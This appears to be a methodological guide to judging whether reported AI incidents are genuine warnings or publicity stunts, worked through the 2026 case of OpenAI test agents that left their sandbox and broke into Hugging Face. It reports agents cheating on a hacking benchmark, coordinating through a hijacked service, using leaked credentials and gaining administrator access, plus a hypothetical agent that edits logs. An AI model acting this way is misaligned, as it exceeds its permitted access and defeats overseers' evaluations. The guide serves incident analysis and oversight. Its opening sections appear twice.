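# Judging whether a reported AI incident is a genuine warning or a publicity stunt

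## What counts as a warning shot, and what counts as a stunt

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or helps to cause, harm or a breach of the rules set for it. News of an incident often spreads before anyone outside the affected organisations can check it, and researchers and officials then have to judge whether it is a genuine warning of worse to come or a publicity stunt. People can apply both labels to the same event. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented the intrusion as the warning that defenders had been dreading. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quoted the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thought OpenAI's statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

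### The terms

Many of the most alarming reports concern agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task by taking many actions of their own, such as running programs or sending messages. An agent can mislead its user, as a chatbot can, but it can also delete the user's files. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. They release models with safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that prevent harmful behavior in ordinary use, but they sometimes switch these off for a test. The transcript records the agent's actions and, if the developer kept it, its written reasoning. It is often the best evidence of what happened, and usually the vendor (the company that built or runs the system) has the only copy.

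A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Authorities disagree on whether it counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires actual harm for an "incident" and classifies a near miss as a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public repository, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to the editor's guide quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Because the event need only be alleged, an entry there shows only that somebody made a claim.

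The legal definitions are narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the European Union's AI Act ties a "serious incident" to harm that has already occurred. California's SB 53 mostly does the same, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That clause excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. An agent that escapes its sandbox but is blocked before it does any harm can therefore be a hazard for the OECD and an incident for the database, but not a serious incident under the EU Act. The broader definitions are more useful for judging warnings, because an event that does little damage can still be informative about the next one.

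A warning shot is a real event, limited in harm, that gives good reason to expect a larger harm of the same kind. A publicity stunt is an event that someone stages, invents or knowingly misdescribes to win attention or advantage. Much of what critics call a stunt is a slanted report, which is an account of a real event worded or selected to suit whoever reports it. The difference matters because showing that a report is slanted does not show that the event didn't happen. In the same interview, Hutchins accused OpenAI of being "completely reckless" with its models, a complaint that makes sense only if the break-in was real. Even a highly contrived laboratory test is neither a stunt nor a slanted report if the researchers describe the test and its conditions openly.

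### Three questions inside one

Deciding whether a reported AI incident is a warning shot or a stunt involves three questions: did the event happen as described, did the AI cause it, and does it foretell a larger harm? For a warning shot, the answer to all three is yes. For a stunt, the answer to the first is no because someone deliberately misrepresented the event. Many reports are neither, and four invented cases show how the answers to the three questions can differ.

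Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to clear its appointment backlog. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to remove a limit on overnight bookings, and edits the log. A nurse notices within the hour, and no patient is harmed. An accurate report of this incident would be important because the same product runs in forty other hospitals, and nothing about the incident was specific to this one.

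A hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer that it will burn down his house. The report is true, since the screenshot is authentic and the AI did produce the words. But it is trivial, because the customer had asked the chatbot to play an arsonist and the chatbot can only send text.

A security firm announces that an AI agent "broke into a bank in nine minutes". An agent did get in, but the firm's staff had picked the bank, supplied a working login and started the clock after three days of failed attempts. The claim is true but slanted. An assessor who corrects for the slant still has evidence that an agent can break into a bank when people choose the target and give it a working login.

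Finally, a campaign group circulates a forged transcript in which a bookkeeping agent moves a client's money to rent servers for a copy of itself. A real agent with access to payments might still do this. Neither the forgery nor its exposure is evidence about that danger, so an assessor should go back to whatever they believed about it before reading the transcript.

The reporter's motive is relevant to all three questions, but it doesn't answer any of them or make the event false. A vendor that sells powerful models gains from a reputation for power, which is a reason to check whether it has inflated the AI's autonomy, the share of the decisions that the AI made without human direction. The same vendor loses customers if it looks careless, which is a reason to check what it left out. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is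 if one explanation is true than if another is. If a company would have made the same announcement whether the event was serious or minor, the announcement's likelihood ratio is close to one, and a reader should look for other evidence of how serious the event was.

### Will there be warning shots?

Writers on AI risk have used the phrase "warning shot" to describe imagined events for well over a decade, and they disagree about how much harm an event must cause to count as one.

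## What counts as a warning shot, and what counts as a stunt

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or helped to cause, harm or a breach of the rules people had set for it. News of such events often spreads before anyone outside the affected organisations can check it, and researchers and officials then have to judge whether the event is a genuine warning of worse to come or a publicity stunt. The same event can be called both. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described the intrusion as the warning defenders had been dreading, while Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quoted the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thought OpenAI's statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

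### The terms

Many of the most alarming reports concern agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task by taking many actions of their own, such as running programs or sending messages. An agent can mislead its user, as a chatbot that only answers questions can, but it can also delete the user's files. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. They release models with safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop harmful behavior in ordinary use), but sometimes relax these for a test. The best evidence of what happened is often the transcript, which records the agent's actions and, where the developer kept it, its written reasoning. Often only the vendor, the company that built or runs the system, has the transcript.

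A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Authorities disagree on whether it counts as an incident. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) require actual harm for an "incident" and classify near misses as a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public repository, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to the editor's guide quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Because the event need only be "alleged", an entry there records that somebody made a claim.

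Legal definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them and finds that the European Union's AI Act ties a "serious incident" to harm that has already occurred. California's SB 53 mostly does the same, with an exception for a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That exception doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. If an agent escapes its sandbox but does no damage, the event can therefore be a hazard for the OECD and an incident for the database, but not a serious incident under the EU's AI Act. The broader usage is more helpful for judging warnings, because an event that does little damage can still be informative about the next one.

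A warning shot is a real event, limited in harm, that gives good reason to expect a larger harm of the same kind. A publicity stunt is an event that someone stages, invents or knowingly misdescribes to win attention or advantage. Critics also use "stunt" for a slanted report, in which a real event is described selectively or worded to suit the reporter. Showing that a report is slanted does not show that the event didn't happen. Hutchins, in the same article, accused OpenAI of being "completely reckless" with its models, a complaint that makes sense only if the break-in was real. A laboratory test is not a stunt if its authors describe it openly, including its contrived conditions, even if the set-up is odd.

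### Three questions inside one

Telling a warning shot from a stunt involves three questions: did the event happen as described, did the AI cause it, and does it foretell a larger harm? A report describes a warning shot only if the answer to all three is yes. It describes a stunt if someone deliberately misdescribed the event. Many reports fit neither description, and four invented cases show how the answer can be yes to some of the questions and no to others.

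Suppose a hospital group assigns an agent to clear its appointment backlog. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to lift a limit on overnight bookings, and edits the log. A nurse notices within the hour, and no patient is harmed. A report of these events would be true, and it would be important because the same product runs in forty other hospitals and nothing about the case was unique to this one.

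Suppose an authentic screenshot shows a hardware shop's chatbot telling a customer that it will burn down his house. The incident is real but trivial, because the chatbot can only send text and the customer had asked it to play an arsonist.

A security firm announces that an AI agent "broke into a bank in nine minutes". The agent did get in, but the firm's staff had picked the bank, supplied a working login and started the clock after three days of failed attempts. The announcement is true but slanted. An assessor who corrects for the slant still has evidence that the agent can complete the last stage of a break-in when people choose the target and supply a login.

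Finally, a campaign group circulates a forged transcript in which a bookkeeping agent moves a client's money to rent servers for a copy of itself. The danger is plausible, because a real agent with access to payments might do this. But the forgery isn't evidence either way, so an assessor should return to whatever they believed about the danger before reading it.

The reporter's motive is evidence on these questions but doesn't settle any of them. A vendor gains from a reputation for powerful models, which is a reason to check whether it has exaggerated the AI's autonomy, meaning the share of decisions the AI made without human direction. But it loses customers if it looks careless, so it is also worth checking what it left out. A useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. If a company would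 have made the same announcement whether the event was grave or minor, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to one, and a reader needs other evidence to judge how grave the event was.

### Will warning shots come, and will anyone notice?

Writers on AI risk were arguing about warning shots years before the incidents of 2026, and they disagree about how much harm the term implies. The glossary entry *Warning shot* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, reserves it for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, insists that by definition nothing bad happens in a warning shot, because otherwise people would call it a shot. Two people who both predict warning shots may therefore disagree about whether millions of people will die in them.

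The case for expecting warning shots is that weaker AI systems arrive before stronger ones. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them, because they are worse at foreseeing detection. If AI systems tend to seek power that their designers did not intend them to have, developers should see clumsy attempts first. Carlsmith quotes Ben Garfinkel, who concluded in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic and would presumably not carry on regardless.

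This argument is stronger when there are many systems. A hundred hostile systems might each estimate how many years of preparation a successful attack needs. If the true answer is twenty and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, the lowest estimate will average about ten. The most overconfident system therefore attacks first, with about half the preparation it needs. With only three systems, the lowest estimate averages nearly seventeen, and the effect mostly disappears. The effect also depends on the systems making independent errors, which copies of a single model might not do.

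Carlsmith nonetheless thinks relying on warnings is overoptimistic. More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will detect, so visible failures may become rarer whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. Attempted fixes can also hide the problem, since penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get detected. *Will there be warning shots?* makes a stronger claim. This page, on the If Anyone Builds It companion site to a 2025 book that argues for halting frontier AI development, argues that there may be no stage at which AI systems are both unambiguously alarming and still harmless, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. On this view, any disaster that people survive will come from a much less intelligent system, and AI companies will be able to blame that lack of intelligence or the terrorist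 who used the system.

Branwen objects that people may not recognize a warning shot when they see one. Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened users with death and with the police in early 2023. Since it could carry out neither threat, people found it funny, set it to music and got used to it, while the company treated it as a bug to patch. Branwen concludes that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to worry once a warning shot arrives therefore hasn't said what evidence would convince them. People also interpret near misses differently. One observer is frightened, while another infers that the danger was overblown because nothing happened. This is why investigators of industrial accidents keep finding series of earlier warning signs that were ignored.

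The objection is a good one against anyone who waits for an incident that impresses them. It is weaker against a definition based on evidence, like the one above, and an assessor can weaken it further by writing down in advance which observations would count. Some people will need a lot of evidence. A comment on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited a study of sceptics about AI risk. Even escalating disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

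A warning shot that persuades people may still change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build human-level AI as a game in which the winner takes nearly everything. A warning shot raises the players' estimate of the damage a catastrophe would do, but coming second is still worth almost nothing, so the pressure to deploy first remains. Players speed up if they trust their own system more than their rival's. The exception is a shock severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability. The model's result depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption.

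Another LessWrong post, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, lists what an event needs to bring about restraint. Among other things, it must be sudden, surprising and visceral, and people must believe AI caused it, though the post concedes that it isn't critical whether AI actually did. The two cyberattacks it compares show that public impact is only loosely related to technical seriousness. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, without touching the pipeline's controls, and drivers queued for petrol while the White House stepped in. A 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but left little impression outside the security profession. Since an event could meet the post's criteria even if AI didn't cause it, public reaction is a poor test of whether a warning is genuine.

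Events since late 2025 support part of each side's case. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay of August 2026, collects earlier incidents that drew little lasting response. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several operations. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and took hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic mentioned, deep in a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had escaped its sandbox and posted on public web pages without instruction. Visible failures did occur, then, and officials mostly did not act on them. But people directed the attacks in the first two cases, which makes them warnings about misuse. Only the Mythos case resembles what Carlsmith had in mind. The essay suggests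 that the July intrusion got attention partly because the vendors themselves stressed that it mattered. If that is right, the attention an incident gets depends a good deal on who raises the concern.

### The two errors

An assessor can err by believing a false alarm or by dismissing a real one. After the July intrusion, people were accused of both errors. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, accused observers of uncritically accepting an industry-led story about the power of agents, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the marketing-stunt theory "ridiculous".

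Acting on a false alarm wastes effort, can produce bad rules and gives free advertising to whoever raised it. Dismissing a real warning leaves the cause in place, so the incident can happen again. If dismissing a real warning would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, precautions are worth taking once the probability that the warning is real passes one in ten. Just above that threshold, the assessor should still say that the report is probably wrong, because the harm from each error affects what to do, not how likely the warning is to be real.

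Fear of embarrassment can keep people from acting on a genuine warning. Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* draws on an experiment in which students alone in a room with signs of fire acted 75% of the time. People hesitate when others are present, which Yudkowsky attributes more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the fire. Each exposed stunt presumably makes that fear worse.

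### Who reports, and in what order to check

Reports come from vendors, victims, security firms, officials, journalists and campaigners. Vendors see the most, and the law relies on them to report what they see. Sidhu and colleagues give deadlines of two to fifteen days under the EU Act and fifteen days under SB 53, or 24 hours where life is in imminent danger. But vendors' automated monitors miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. Victims see the damage but often not what caused it. Security firms provided the details of the Mexican case, for which Anthropic never issued a dedicated alert. Officials receive some reports that the public never sees, and campaigners gather cases that support a policy.

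*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the OECD's incident monitor draws on news outlets. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of one event can appear as separate entries. A rising count may therefore partly reflect growing media interest.

For the order of work there is a partial model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a sequence of eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, and ran ten cases through it. The first gate is whether AI was a causal factor; the last is whether a near miss has revealed a failure that could affect other systems. One case, an exposed database on a platform for agents, scored two to three for actual harm on a scale whose top level is five, with the potential for four to five. Only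 the final gate caught it. The sequence starts from documented incidents, however, and none of its criteria asks whether the event happened as described. An assessor with a fresh news story has to begin further back:

1. Trace the story to its earliest source and split it into separate claims.
2. Weigh the vendor's account.
3. Compare it with what victims, security firms and campaigners report.
4. Settle attribution, meaning who or what carried out the act and on whose instructions, and then the degree of autonomy.
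5. Look for an independent check, and ask how independent it is.
6. Decide whether the incident foretells a larger harm.

Confirming that an event happened before looking for its cause avoids unnecessary work, but officials may have to take precautions before they finish investigating. Gomez and colleagues escalate some cases immediately, whether or not harm is confirmed, including the theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control over its system.

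## The running example: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Within six weeks both companies and two outside research groups had published accounts of the intrusion. The accounts agree on the main facts but differ on several points that could have seemed settled to an early reader.

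The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof that the break-in worked.

### The accounts, in order of publication

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on July 16. It reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion and accessed some internal datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents. The company had told law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could attribute the breach only to an "AI agent framework".

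On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards so that the test would measure their full hacking ability, and it said they had broken in to get the test's solutions. It called these findings preliminary. Some readers, including Hutchins in a LinkedIn post that Straight Arrow quoted, complained that the statement read like marketing. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that by July 24, people across the industry were asking for a fuller account. One was Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

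Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions. In the summary, Hugging Face also gives the motive as stealing the test solutions, "as far as we were able to infer". OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement on July 28. On July 29, Hugging Face amended its timeline to say that Modal, a cloud computing company, had not been hacked.

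In a talk on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI traced the trouble back to May. Willison (2026) turned the talk into a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to the timeline, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

Three documents followed on August 26. OpenAI published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which called the incident a "warning shot". Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published the third, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It drew on about 1,300 transcripts that they had examined at OpenAI's offices, mostly with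 the help of AI.

### What happened

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, after earlier agent activity had caused an outage. According to Wijk and colleagues, it launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many were given exercises that may have no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been answered correctly by any of its models. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

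On July 8 some agents reached the public internet. They also turned an internal service meant to supply them with software packages into an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the main board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 9 agents took over an application run by one of Modal's customers and used it as their base. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board.

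The break-in began early on July 11, a Saturday, when an agent got Hugging Face's systems to disclose internal files. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands there. About 700 agents took part, including hundreds that dropped other projects to join. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

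At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed them. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Because the attack had lost most of its participants by then, the damage is a poor guide to what the full group could have done with more time.

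OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that prepare users' datasets for display. The agents also copied four private code repositories. In a summary quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face says the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, and did not affect any other models or datasets that customers use. OpenAI's report describes agents reading rows from private datasets, but it doesn't make clear whether all of these datasets are among the five.

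These figures come from different records. Hugging Face counted the actions using logs it recovered from the agents' base and matched to its own. The numbers of workers and repositories come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues searched OpenAI's transcripts for the board's address and found it in those of 1,196 agents. The end date, July 13, is the most certain fact because Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's investigation and the transcripts all support it.

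### Numbers that seem to disagree

Published accounts give several durations for the attack, because they measure different things:

- **Four and a half days** is the length of the whole campaign that Hugging Face reconstructed, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* uses this figure. It includes two days in which the agents were still working from other people's systems.
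- **Two and a half days** is the time they spent inside Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of internal files to 04:38 on July 11, which is 2.4 days before the last recovered action.
- **Under 13 hours** covers only the spread from one worker to several groups of machines.
- **May to July 19** is the span of OpenAI's own chronology. It takes in the earlier misbehavior during training, and further intrusions into OpenAI's research systems after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

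The count of 17,600 actions is also easy to misread. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, dates about 4,900 of them, more than a quarter, to July 9 and 10, before the agents had got into Hugging Face. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A headline about "17,600 attacks on Hugging Face" would be wrong for both reasons. The figure includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, though, so the true total is probably higher.

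Some differences between the accounts are real disagreements. noze says the agents began running commands on their base at 04:01 on July 9, while OpenAI's table puts the first command at 08:30. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and OpenAI's report says 14. An assessor should record discrepancies like these but needn't resolve them, because neither changes the assessment of who was responsible, how serious the incident was or what it suggests about future incidents.

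### What changed between the accounts

Four changes would have affected an assessor's conclusions:

| Question | First account | Later account | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents do it? | To get the test's solutions (OpenAI, July 21) | Mainly to learn how the test was scored (Wijk and colleagues, August 26) | They were trying to cheat on the test |
| Which model was mainly responsible? | Unclear: GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" both took part (OpenAI, July 21) | A research model never meant for release (OpenAI, August 26) | Both models belonged to OpenAI, and both took part |
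| How many agents were there? | One agent system, number of agents not given (Hugging Face, July 16) | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack (Wijk and colleagues, August 26) | The activity was automated and large in scale |
| Which other organisations did it affect? | None named (OpenAI, July 21) | Four accounts on four other services (OpenAI, July 28), including one that served as storage (OpenAI, August 26) | Hugging Face suffered by far the worst outside damage |

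The evidence for the change of motive is the most complicated. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 participants that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each participant could receive more than one label. The AI labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the AI picked one main motive for each participant, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or records for about 30%.

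This makes sense given what the agents believed. They had already worked out how the test generates its flags, so they had the answers. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked another company partly to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

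The revised motive is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers had no time to check the AI's labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might look for old attempts to see how they were scored. In its August 26 documents, OpenAI still puts more weight on the search for solutions, although it accepts in its summary that worry about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. The agents were almost certainly trying to cheat. Learning about the scorer was probably the larger motive, but a careful human reading of the same 100 transcripts could change the proportions.

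The transcripts also undermine two early claims about what the agents were thinking. On July 21 OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, but 66 of the 100 participants also wanted credentials or computing resources for general use, and 44 were exploring in case they found something useful. On July 29 Forlini suggested that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating, but agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and very few stopped because of it.

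What changed about the main model was mostly its description. "Pre-release" suggested that customers would soon be using the model, but OpenAI said in its July 28 update that they would not. The same model is called an "internal-only research prototype" in that update, "IM1" in OpenAI's August summary and "HPIM" in the METR and Redwood report. According to OpenAI's technical report, it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and training had made it unusually persistent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for roughly 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available, but it took part without its usual safeguards.

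OpenAI's July 28 assurance that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face has also held up, but it is narrower than it may first appear. According to the technical report, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems on July 19. That model was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release, but its later stages of training were different.

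The number of agents changed the nature of the incident as well as its size. Hugging Face's July summary refers throughout to "the agent", and the company had little reason to write anything else, since the activity came through a shared base. OpenAI's records showed that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were dividing up work and passing on stolen credentials. An assessor who had only Hugging Face's account in July would have concluded that a single capable agent was responsible.

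On July 28 Reuters reported that, according to Modal, OpenAI's agent had also accessed Modal's systems. In an amendment the next day, Hugging Face explained that the agents had got into an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. OpenAI disclosed that the agents had accessed four accounts on other services. They used one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two.

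The early claims that held up were mostly about things the claimant could observe directly. Hugging Face's initial count of more than 17,000 events barely changed, and later evidence supported its statement that agents had run the intrusion from end to end. OpenAI's admission that its models were responsible also held up. Guesses about things the claimant couldn't observe were less accurate. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model tricked out of its safeguards or an openly downloadable model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong because Hugging Face had not considered that the model's developer might be running it.

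Early statements understated the extent of the incident. Later ones gave an earlier start date, more agents and more organisations. Such revisions are to be expected while investigators are still searching logs, so an assessor should read "we have found no evidence of" in a first statement as covering only what has been searched so far.

OpenAI's July 21 statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally was accurate but easy to misread. The technical report dates the alert that led to the discovery to July 19, six days after the agents' last recovered action at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident.

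### Dating each judgement

Someone who concluded on July 22 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to steal test answers was reasoning well from what was public. The same sentence, repeated without a date in September, would be out of date. The practical rule is to date every judgement and to write next to it the later finding that would change it. An assessor following this case might have kept notes like these:

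- **July 17.** An automated agent broke into Hugging Face. The source is the victim's own statement. The model and the people behind it are unknown. *Would change if:* a developer or host finds matching activity in its logs.
- **July 22.** OpenAI's models did it during a test, in order to steal the solutions. Both companies agree on who did it, but the motive is OpenAI's reading of its own records. *Would change if:* outsiders read the transcripts and find another purpose.
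- **August 27.** About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Researchers from outside OpenAI reached this view using data that OpenAI supplied. *Would change if:* people check the AI's labels and disagree with them.

The assessor can use the second column of such a record to decide what to look for next. The column also reduces the work of updating the record when a new document comes out. On August 26, for example, the July 22 entry needed a new motive, but its statement about who was responsible could stay.

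The finding should be specific enough that someone could recognise it. "Would change if more information emerges" is too vague because it applies to every judgment. The agents that stopped together on July 12 are a better example. If a crash or a routine limit on running time stopped them, the rest of the chronology can stay as it is. If an employee stopped them deliberately because of what they were doing, somebody at OpenAI knew of the problem a week before the July 19 alert, and the account of how the company found out would have to be rewritten.

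## Tracing a story to its source and separating its claims

Most people learn of an AI incident from a headline written several steps away from anyone who saw what happened. An assessor should first trace the story back to the earliest account from someone with direct knowledge, such as an engineer at the vendor, an administrator at the affected organization or an official who took part in a test. The first person to mention an event in public may not have that knowledge. If a politician is repeating what a general told him, the assessor has to trace the claim back to the general.

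It helps to read the original account in full, because people tend to drop its qualifications when they quote it. The assessor should save a copy, since publishers amend their pages, and should record the dates of the event and the article separately. Headlines deserve the least weight, because the writer is often an editor who has spoken to none of the sources.

### Splitting the story

A story about an alarming AI usually combines five claims:

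1. An event occurred.
2. An AI system was involved.
3. The AI acted without instruction.
4. Harm followed.
5. The event was new in kind.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A victim's logs can show that someone broke in, but often not whether an AI did it. To find out whether the AI acted without instruction, an assessor needs the prompts it received, which usually only the vendor or the user has. To establish that an event is new, someone has to search the record of earlier incidents, which the people reporting it may not have done.

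Each claim also needs its own level of confidence. Suppose an assessor thinks it 80% likely that the event occurred, and gives each of the four later claims an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that the whole story is true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the story is probably wrong somewhere even though each part is believable. Separate confidence levels also help the assessor avoid dismissing a whole story because one claim is false. If the event turns out not to be new, the other four claims are as likely as they were before.

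Some claims need splitting further. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the claim that the agents acted without instruction is only partly true. OpenAI had prompted its models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", as Straight Arrow reported, but it had not told them to attack another company.

### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence services have a standard way of recording confidence, known as the Admiralty code or NATO code. British naval intelligence developed it around the time of the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The grader gives the source a letter for reliability and the information a number for credibility. The wording varies slightly between manuals, but the scales are these:

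| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record, competence and access. The number depends on whether the information makes sense, fits what else is known and has been independently confirmed. A usually reliable source can pass on a doubtful rumour (B4), and a habitual liar can report something that three other people also saw (E1). With a single overall score, an assessor could not tell these cases apart and would be tempted to judge each report by its source's reputation alone.

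F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgement, though they are easy to mistake for the worst grades because they come last. An unknown person who leaks a document for the first time gets an F. An E would require evidence that they had been wrong or dishonest before.

Different claims from one source can deserve different numbers. Hugging Face's first statement about its break-in deserved perhaps a B2 for the intrusion, which the company could see in its own systems, and a B3 for its mistaken guess about what kind of model was responsible. The intrusion claim's number improved to 1 when OpenAI, working from separate records, admitted that its models had done it.

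The code's numbers are not probabilities, and two careful graders may disagree about whether a source is a B or a C. Many people who report AI incidents also have no track record to judge. The grades below are therefore open to argument, but writing them down lets readers see which judgments they disagree with.

### Ten articles, one source

A claim is rated 1 only if independent sources confirm it, and many articles repeating the same claim can be mistaken for confirmation. Straight Arrow found that, after OpenAI's July statement, national media mostly adopted the company's framing of the Hugging Face intrusion. CNBC's headline stated as fact that the models had broken out, while ABC7's began with "OpenAI says". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that this was partly because deadlines leave journalists little time to do more than repeat a well-told story.

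Counting articles that repeat a press release as independent sources can greatly inflate a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader gives a company's claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of one to four. The company then issues a press release that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This raises the odds to three to four, or a probability of about 43%. Ten articles that only repeat the press release shouldn't change that figure, because they would read the same whether or not the claim was true. A reader who mistakes them for ten independent sources will multiply the original odds by three ten times, reaching odds of more than 14,000 to one in favor of the claim.

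An article adds evidence only where its author did original work, such as obtaining a log or finding a witness whom the company did not supply. An outside expert who has read only the press release can say whether its claims are plausible, but can't confirm them. If several articles contain the same mistake, they probably share a source, and the assessor should look for it.

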